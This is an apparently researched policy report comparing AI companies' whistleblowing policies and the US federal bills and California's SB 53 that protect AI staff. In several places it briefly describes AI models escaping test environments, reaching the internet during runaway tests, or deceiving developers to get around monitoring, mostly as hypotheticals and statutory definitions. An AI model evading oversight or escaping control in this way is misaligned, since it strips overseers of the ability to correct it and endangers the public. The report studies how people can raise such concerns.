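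Anthropic described more generous protections in a survey reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It said it covered former employees, contractors, suppliers and people who help whistleblowers, and that reportable concerns included credible dangers that broke no specific policy. It also said it protected staff who went to outside parties in every situation the institute listed, including an imminent risk of serious harm and an internal investigation that missed its deadline. The institute's question gave regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outside parties. If Anthropic's private policies contain all this, publishing them would do the company little harm and would give its staff a firmer assurance than boxes ticked in a survey.

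Anthropic does not seem to promise whistleblowers a quick reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), completed the month before Anthropic published its policy, gave the company zero both for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months.

### OpenAI's revised policy

OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the new policy as protecting employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law and company policies. The policy covers employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Former employees, such as most of the named signatories of the open letter, appear only in an appendix for the European Union. Under the policy, contractors should go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency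 or involves OpenAI's staff. That could cause delay if the contractor's employer made the mistake being reported, as Irregular did in its tests for Meta and Anthropic.

The main change is a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which OpenAI defines as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The person raising the concern doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a law or a policy. This definition is close to what Saunders means by a risk-related concern, and much broader than the scope of Anthropic's published policy, which covers a single framework.

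OpenAI would like staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussions first, but it lets them go at any time to the Compliance team or to the anonymous Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says it cannot identify people who use the Integrity Line anonymously, though staff have no way to check this.

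This review is meant to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation. Compliance may end the review if it concludes that the concern is about a business decision the appropriate people have already made.

The reported warning about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach shows why this could be a problem. OpenAI's policy covers such a warning, because it lists weaknesses in monitoring as an example of a safety concern. But the right people, the company's executives, had already heard the warning and made their decision. A reviewer could follow the policy and still change nothing, unless she decided that the executives had lacked important information or that the board should hear about it.

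AIWI praised OpenAI for introducing deadlines. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases. But it lists these times under misconduct. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. An employee with a safety concern who waits 30 days before calling a journalist, like Saunders's imaginary Eve, would have no deadline to cite.

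OpenAI allows staff to contact outside authorities without telling the company, and promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. The authorities it names include the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general, who takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. The promise does not extend to staff who contact independent experts or journalists. OpenAI lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct that it expects employees to report, and they can do so through the same hotline that takes warnings about dangerous models.

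The European appendix is more permissive. It explains that EU law may protect someone who goes public if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. These conditions resemble the letter's fourth principle. OpenAI already has to follow them in Europe, which makes it harder to argue that a company could not function under such rules.

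By AIWI's preliminary count, the revision fully or partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received the findings, so the campaign may deserve only some of the credit.

OpenAI responded to the objection about its legal team by putting Compliance in charge of the hotline and of tracking each report. AIWI welcomed this but considered the objection only partly met, because OpenAI has not shown how independent Compliance is of its lawyers and executives. The company also has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps a lawyer's discussions with a client secret. If it claimed privilege, a dismissed whistleblower might never see what investigators had said about her report.

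AIWI found other gaps. Reporters who disagree with an outcome have no stated way to appeal or to take the matter directly to the board's safety committee. The policy also leaves out several things California law requires, such as monthly updates to the reporter and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things in practice, but staff can't rely on procedures they haven't been told about.

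### Companies that have not published a policy

xAI's December 2025 framework contained just two sentences on whistleblowing. The first allowed employees to report anonymously, with protection from retaliation, if they thought the company was not following the framework. The second assured them of "whistleblower protections" when they told government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". Neither sentence appears in the version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. That version lists only "employee escalation" among the ways in which the company might learn of an incident.

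xAI may still offer the same protections internally. But it removed the public statement of them from a framework that borrows its terms from the EU's code of practice for AI models, and the code recommends the opposite. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the code gives publishing a whistleblower policy on the company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture.

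In late 2025, xAI said in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (*Survey Responses*, 2025) that its private whistleblowing policy covers only violations of the law. Staff can report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a public authority. The company offered anonymity but no specific technical measures to guarantee it, set no deadlines and did not specify which forms of retaliation it forbade. It said it had not published the policy because it "only applies to xAI employees", though the same is true of most staff policies, including those that other companies publish.

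Google DeepMind works under Google's public code of conduct, which explains how employees and contractors can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Its detailed whistleblowing policies are private, but it described them in a Future of Life Institute survey. It said staff could report anonymously to a board member, an ethics officer or an independent third party, among others. It also said that it acknowledged reports within seven days, gave an update within 30 and reached an outcome within 90, and that staff could go to regulators or other outsiders if it missed those deadlines. No other company in the survey claimed to offer as much. However, AIWI cites an assessment of the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

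Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that the public could not obtain it. Meta does publish a hotline address, a description of how it investigates and a promise not to retaliate. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when Transformer asked whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies.

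AIWI placed the French company Mistral at Level 0. Mistral also came last overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), though that ranking covers safety in general. Neither organisation rated Amazon's whistleblowing policy.

### How the policies compare with the letter

The table compares each company's commitments with the four principles of the open letter. The companies' survey answers date from late 2025. Outsiders can check only OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers against a published policy, and those only in part.

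| Company and latest public text | 1. No gagging of criticism | 2. Anonymous reports to board, regulators and an independent body | 3. Freedom to raise concerns openly | 4. No retaliation for going public after other processes fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**: policy of 12 January 2026 | Mostly: no non-disparagement clauses unless mutual | Partly: anonymous line to Compliance, which may tell a board committee; staff may contact regulators | Internally and to public authorities | Only where EU law requires it |
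| **Anthropic**: RSP policy of December 2025 | Yes, by its survey answer | Partly: anonymous line to a company officer, for RSP breaches only | Internal forum for safety suggestions | Yes, by its survey answer |
| **xAI**: framework of 30 June 2026 | No public commitment | No longer mentioned | "Employee escalation" only | No: survey answer limited to regulators |
| **Google DeepMind**: Google's code of conduct | Partly: survey answer admits clauses that limit public disclosure | Largely, by its survey answer | Code forbids retaliation | Yes, by its survey answer |
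| **Meta**: code of conduct | No public commitment | Partly: anonymous hotline | Code forbids retaliation | No public commitment |
| **Mistral**: existence of a policy only | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The companies have made the most progress on the first principle, where the OpenAI scandal embarrassed them most. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI told the institute that it kept only mutual ones, but acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could still affect "some forms of public disclosure".

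No published policy provides the anonymous process that the letter describes. OpenAI and Anthropic both send anonymous reports to people on their own payroll, who decide what to do about them. An outside firm may run the hotline software and pass on the reports, but it does not judge whether a model is dangerous. By the letter's standard, neither company has an adequate process, so their employees would not yet have to exhaust internal channels before going public.

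The Future of Life Institute's scores for whistleblowing policies look more encouraging than the table, but they depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. In November 2025 the institute gave Google an average of 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. In July, the *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* had given Google only 1.54, and had given 8.35 to a model policy based on the international standard for whistleblowing systems. Google published no new policy between the two assessments, but it did answer the institute's survey. Anthropic also answered the survey, and its score almost doubled.

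Some of the marks are hard to reconcile with the written rules. The institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media once other channels have failed. OpenAI had ticked the box for full protection of outside reporting, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. The policy it issued two months later doesn't promise protection for disclosure to the media outside Europe. The institute also gave Google and Anthropic full marks on this item, but their policies are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they are any clearer.

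The low marks are more convincing, because companies had an incentive to claim credit where they could. All eight companies the institute scored, three of them Chinese, got zero on whether they let whistleblowers appeal, measure how well their whistleblowing systems work and have an outsider certify those systems. Anthropic has since promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI says the company has informally shared some figures on the use of its channel with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic would become the first AI company to reach Level 2 if it regularly published such figures, along with what happened to the reports and to the people who made them.

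## The case for legislation, and the bills before the US Congress

A company can weaken or withdraw even a generous whistleblowing policy whenever it chooses. xAI's safety framework promised to protect whistleblowers until the company removed that promise in June 2026, and Anthropic can shrink the list of things its staff may report by rewriting its own framework. Advocates of legislation want Congress to create protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. A company could not withdraw that protection.

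### Whether a company's promise binds it

Employees can sometimes enforce a company policy in court, because many state courts treat a clear promise in a staff handbook as part of the employment contract. In the 1985 case Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a manual promising to dismiss staff only for good cause could bind the employer, unless it carried a prominent disclaimer. Many employers have since added a disclaimer stating that the handbook creates no contract and that everyone works at will.

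An employer may also be able to withdraw a binding promise. In Asmus v. Pacific Bell (2000), the Supreme Court of California held that a company could end a job-security policy with no fixed term if it had kept the policy for a reasonable time and gave reasonable notice. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California and could presumably drop a promise not to retaliate in the same way. An employee who wins a contract case also normally gets money for her losses rather than her job back.

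The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, says the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped convince some lawmakers that existing law had gaps. One of them was Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. He wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements in 2024, and his office says he wants a statute that makes staff's protections "crystal clear".

Many experts supported whistleblower protections before Congress had a bill to consider. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, 66% to 75% agreed that whistleblower protections would reduce it. Agreement was higher for reporting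 safety incidents and sharing security information, at 70% to 91%. But of the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues prioritized, whistleblower protections had the most even support across the four risks, perhaps because an employee can warn about any of them.

However, a quarter to a third of the experts did not agree, and only about six of the 76 worked in industry. The survey also assumed that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators, so its results don't show whether Congress could write a law that worked as intended.

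### What staff could report under S. 1792

The most detailed attempt so far is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against them for making a protected report. The ban also covers the terms of "post-employment", which matters to people who still hold shares in a company they have left.

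One of the two kinds of problem staff could report is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire an advanced AI system by theft or other means. The system must be roughly as capable as the best of its time. Saunders's allegation about OpenAI's access controls fits this definition well, and he would not have had to show that anyone had stolen anything. The Hugging Face breach does not fit it, because nobody was trying to steal OpenAI's models.

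The other reportable problem, an "AI violation", can be a breach of any federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Reports of such a failure go beyond what most whistleblower laws cover, because the employee does not have to identify a broken law.

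Congress took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Courts have applied it for three decades without requiring a catastrophe, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). But the standard does exclude vague fears, so Saunders's forecast about artificial general intelligence, which identifies no particular harm, would probably not qualify by itself. An employee who warned that agents under test could reach the internet and attack other companies would have a much better case.

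The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is new to federal whistleblower law. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, written for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and that the company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. OpenAI, for example, could say that its on-call staff responded appropriately when they looked into an alert and let the runaway test continue.

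Gitau and colleagues somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill also protects people who "reasonably" believe that they are reporting a violation. An employee could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected. But when she first tells her manager about a danger, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure for her to report. Read literally, the bill could protect her second warning but not her first. If the aim was to give companies time to fix a problem, it would have been better to protect the first warning and set a deadline for the company's reply.

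The bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects internal reports to the employee's supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate or act. It does not cover reports to journalists, outside scientists or the independent expert body that the open letter proposed, so an employee who goes public has no protection under the bill, even after every other process has failed.

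It also would not have helped Kokotajlo, because OpenAI threatened his equity for refusing to sign a contract, before he had reported anything to anyone on the list.

### Complaints, remedies and waivers

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor, which would follow the procedures of an existing aviation whistleblower law. Gitau and colleagues explain that under these procedures she has to show only that her report was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and she has not delayed it in bad faith, she may sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* calls this option critical because administrative cases often take a long time.

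The time limits in S. 1792 need clarifying. The bill bars lawsuits more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee learned or should have learned the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten years. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean that the later of the first two dates applies. That would explain why the bill needs a ten-year limit, but the bill does not say so explicitly. The aviation law also gives employees just 90 days to file the initial complaint, and S. 1792 sets no other deadline for that step. An employee who missed it might be unable to sue, even within the bill's longer limits for lawsuits.

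An employee who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, and receives twice her lost pay with interest, plus compensation that includes her legal costs. A researcher fired from a job paying $300,000 a year who wins after two years without work would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. Having to pay double might make a company hesitate to fire her, though one worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford it.

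Under S. 1792, no contract or company policy could waive these rights or force an employee into arbitration before she sought relief. OpenAI's 2024 exit contract included clauses meant to do both. The company could still have written them under the bill, but they would not have stopped a former employee from bringing a claim under the Act.

### Where the bills stand

S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley's office announced that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it. More than a year after its introduction, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both the bill and its House counterpart, H.R. 3460, as "Introduced". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill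 that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, sought a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence authorization bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors, though S. 1792 already covered them.

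On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill's negotiated text, which combines the version the committee approved in June with the one the House passed in July. The committee's announcement does not mention AI whistleblowers. If the amendment was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate, only the negotiators could have added it to the final text. Both chambers must still pass the bill, and the president must sign it, before it becomes law.

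In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also sponsors H.R. 3460, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft would protect employees and contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. Its remedies match those in S. 1792, but the summary does not mention reports of dangers that break no law.

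The draft partly makes up for this by legally requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee could report a company for ignoring its own rules. But the employee could not use the same provision to complain that the rules were too weak or that the company had just relaxed them.

For three years, the draft would also preempt, or block, state laws aimed at the development of AI models. Trahan's office, in its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), describes the bargain as raising the best state protections to a national standard. Whistleblower groups had opposed federal preemption six months earlier. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they argued that it would remove the only existing AI safety standards, since the states had acted while Congress had not. The June draft at least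 offers federal standards in exchange. Whether staff would gain depends on which state they work in, because some state laws already protect warnings about dangers that the draft seems to leave out.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers expected the draft to fail, given opposition from parts of the industry and from members of Congress. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

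On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same framework. None of its nine sections deals with whistleblowers, but it would stop states from imposing their own rules on safety transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. State bans on retaliation might survive, since the bill does not list retaliation among the subjects closed to states. But it could override some of the rules whose breach staff in those three states can now report.

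The FRONTIER Act and S. 1792 would work better together. The FRONTIER Act would create a senior official for AI security in the Department of Commerce and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An employee worried about a dangerous test could then report it to a department with the power to stop it. But without S. 1792 or a similar law, no federal law written for AI staff would protect her job if she did.

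Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted the House to start amending the FRONTIER Act in September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he hoped to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach. *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, listed no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

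### What AIWI's authors would add

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to pass S. 1792, but they think its protection would come too late for an employee still deciding whether to speak. The bill would let her defeat a confidentiality agreement in court after she made a report, but it would not stop her employer from asking her to sign a frightening one. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

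SEC Rule 21F-17 already addresses this problem. A company breaks the rule by imposing an agreement that impedes people from reporting to the SEC, whether or not the agreement silences anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar ban for AI companies, but they concede that companies keep writing unenforceable agreements because the agreements still work. A less burdensome addition would be to require employers to tell staff about their rights. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends such notices, but S. 1792 does not require them.

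The bill would also give little protection to people who test AI systems but are not on the developer's payroll. It covers only people whom the developer pays, so it would not stop a developer from cutting off an academic's access to a model after she finds a dangerous flaw. Staff of outside testing firms are in a similar position. If an employee of Irregular, the contractor that ran safety tests for Meta, had reported Meta's mistakes, the bill would have stopped Irregular from punishing her, but it would not clearly have stopped Meta from demanding that Irregular take her off the project.

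Congress has had to close this kind of gap before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected people who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Department of Labor read the law so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that the law also covers contractors' employees. The same department would receive complaints under S. 1792, so it would be unwise to let it decide who is protected.

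S. 1792 doubles an employee's back pay, but Sayidali and colleagues still worry about equity because the bill does not specify whether pay includes shares. A court might decide that cancelling vested equity is retaliation and still find a private company's shares too speculative to value. For somebody in Kokotajlo's position, this uncertainty could matter more than the salary. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence naming equity clawbacks as retaliation would fix the problem. That sentence should also cover exclusion from tender offers.

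In their longer July analysis, Gitau and colleagues also ask Congress to protect reports of breaches of state AI laws and to forbid retaliation through an employee's immigration status. A researcher whose visa depends on her job may have to leave the country soon after losing it. Double back pay several years later would do little to help her, so Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to step in as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that a company has retaliated.

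### Paying whistleblowers

S. 1792 would compensate people who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger, but it would not reward them if their reports proved correct. By contrast, under a programme that Congress created in 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By the end of its 2024 financial year it had paid more than $2 billion, including an award of $279 million in 2023.

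The best evidence that rewards bring people forward is still the gap Dyck, Morse and Zingales found between healthcare and other industries. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* adds that whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. The firm earns money from representing whistleblowers in such cases, and its figure doesn't show how much the government would have recovered without paying whistleblowers.

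Rewards of this kind are hard to transfer to AI safety because they come out of penalties. A company that builds a dangerous model without breaking a law pays no penalty, so there is no money to share. S. 1792 contains no fines. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation of the Act, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. But these fines would punish retaliation, so an award taken from them would go to people whom a company had mistreated, regardless of how useful their warnings had been.

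The FRONTIER Act's penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day would be a more suitable source of money for awards. A company that ignored its own safety framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, and an award on the SEC's terms would be between $3 million and $9 million, more than the equity Kokotajlo risked. But because the penalty would grow each day, an employee who noticed the breach on the first day would have a reason to wait until the thirtieth. A fixed award, or a larger share for early reports, would reduce that incentive. Even then, staff would gain more by reporting a breach of the rules than by reporting a greater danger that no rule covered.

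### Objections to the bill

S. 1792 has drawn far less hostility than other AI legislation. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, a podcast about the bill, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI saw no real downside to it and thought the strongest criticism was that it did not go far enough. He may be too generous, since the bill would burden employers in ways its supporters seldom discuss.

The bill's language is vague in places. Companies can look up how courts have applied "substantial and specific danger" to federal agencies, but few of those cases involved dangers as uncertain as those of an untested AI model. They have no precedent for what counts as an "appropriate" response. The bill also applies to all employers, not only those that develop advanced AI, so a hospital or a bank could face a claim over software it bought. This breadth makes sense for the public, because AI systems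 can cause harm when they are badly used as well as when they are badly built, but many employers with no AI safety staff would have to work out what the law required.

Some employees would abuse such a law. A researcher who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a safety report and then claim retaliation, and the prospect of double back pay would give her more reason to try. She would still need a reasonable belief that her report was true, and the company could defend itself with records of her work. Abuse would be more likely if Congress adopted Gitau and colleagues' proposal to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report. Companies could rebut the presumption, but an employee who expected a poor annual review would still have a good reason to file a report shortly before it.

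Companies also worry about leaks. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* acknowledges that lawmakers have to weigh protection for staff against companies' legitimate interest in their trade secrets, and concludes that S. 1792 balances the two better than California's law. The bill avoids the most obvious risk because it doesn't protect disclosures to the press. But an employee could take a sensitive report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill sets no rules for how they must handle it. The open letter's independent body would protect companies better here because it would have a duty of confidentiality.

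The direct costs of S. 1792 look modest. The bill requires no new agency, hotline or audit, so a company that never punished a whistleblower would pay mainly for legal advice and for defending against the occasional weak claim. The Department of Labor would have more cases to hear, and the bill provides no extra money for them. If the department had not decided a case within 180 days, the employee could go to court, but she might have no salary while she waited.

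## What the laws in force in California, other US states and the EU protect

No US federal law is written for AI staff, so an employee's protection depends mostly on where she works. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has had a whistleblower law for AI staff since January 2026. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws, and each also has an AI safety law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection against retaliation since 2 August 2026.

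One example shows how much these laws differ. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model has repeatedly escaped its test environment and reached the internet. The escapes have harmed nobody so far, and she can't name a law the company has plainly broken. She tells her manager, nothing changes, and she reports the escapes to a government authority.

### Who and what California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. Newer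 models have probably lengthened that list.

The Act gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model that leads to injury or property loss, a loss of control that causes injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps everyone in information security, but a court could limit it to the few people who handle catastrophic risks. The engineer very likely counts if her job is to keep models contained, but she may not if she builds products and happened to notice the escapes in a log.

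A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, provided that it stems from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

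- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out many serious dangers. The Meta employees who worried about chatbots and children would not qualify, because no single incident was likely to hurt 50 people. LawAI points out that human-directed cyberattacks of any size are also excluded, as are hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. Meeting the billion-dollar threshold might not be enough if the employee expects only financial losses, since she must still be warning of a danger to public health or safety.

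The escapes in the example fit the third item on the list, and the Act doesn't require harm to have happened already. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the escapes could lead to a catastrophe. She would have a good case if the model was skilled at hacking and could reach hospital networks, and a poor one if it could only post messages on a forum.

She could also report a breach of SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. If her employer had promised in its framework to stop a test after an escape and then carried on, she could report that breach without having to predict a catastrophe. SB 53 makes some of the companies' voluntary promises legally binding. A company may still weaken its framework,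 but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Covered employees may report to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The Act doesn't define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside experts.

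After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, the attorney general may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public can't obtain the report through a public-records request. LawAI is concerned that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The law could therefore fully protect the engineer for warning the attorney general without giving the attorney general the power to stop the tests.

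### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the Act. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on what it has found and done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. This goes further than OpenAI's published policy, which promises only to notify an employee who raises a safety concern once the review is over.

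LawAI notes that anyone covered by SB 53 may use the company's reporting channel in good faith, but the law bans retaliation only against those with reasonable cause to believe what they reported. An honest employee with weak evidence could follow the company's procedure exactly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

The Act also forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. A developer breaches the Act by signing such a contract, even if it never enforces it. Developers must also notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending a letter each year. A company that posts a notice doesn't have to tell anyone whether it considers a particular employee covered. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees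 in the AI Sector* (2025) overstates the notice requirement, describing it as an annual written notice to all employees.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers.

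She can also ask for a temporary order before the trial, for instance to get her job back. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. This may be the most useful remedy in the Act, since a trial could take years. It resembles the early court relief that Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add to S. 1792.

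Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower can recover damages under the Act. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says that relief is limited to court orders and attorneys' fees, while LawAI says damages are also available. LawAI seems to have the better reading, because the Act adds its remedies to those available under every other California law. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest developer the Act counts as "large". The Act's penalty of up to $1 million applies to matters such as ignoring a safety framework or failing to report an incident, but not to retaliation.

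### California's general whistleblower law

Employees who fall outside SB 53's definition can rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. It protects someone who has reasonable cause to believe that her employer has broken a law and reports this to a government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. It doesn't cover contractors or reports of dangers that involve no violation of the law.

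SB 53 made this older statute more useful by imposing new legal duties on AI companies. Any employee, including a product designer or an accountant, can now report that a large developer isn't following its safety framework, has made a materially misleading statement about it, or missed the 15-day deadline for telling the state about a critical safety incident. LawAI observes that this lets employees correct their company's public statements about safety for the first time, though only by telling the authorities.

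If the engineer isn't a covered employee, section 1102.5 protects her only if she can link the escapes to a breach, so she should read her company's framework before she writes her report. If the framework doesn't mention escapes or is vague about them, she has little to rely on. If two colleagues sent the attorney general the same log file, the law might protect only the one on the safety team.

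### The September amendments and the critics

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected more people. In July 2025, the bill covered both employees and contractors of large developers who reported risks or noncompliance, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newspaper, found that amendments between 2 and 5 September removed protection for contractors, board members and most employees, and narrowed the range of problems covered. The committee warned in its September analysis that the changes came so late that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

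Several early supporters were dismayed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower definition threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was big enough. The newspaper concluded that the Act's dense language makes its protection seem broader than it is. It compared SB 53 with federal aviation, car and railway laws, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the Act lacks a proper time limit for claims and a full set of remedies.

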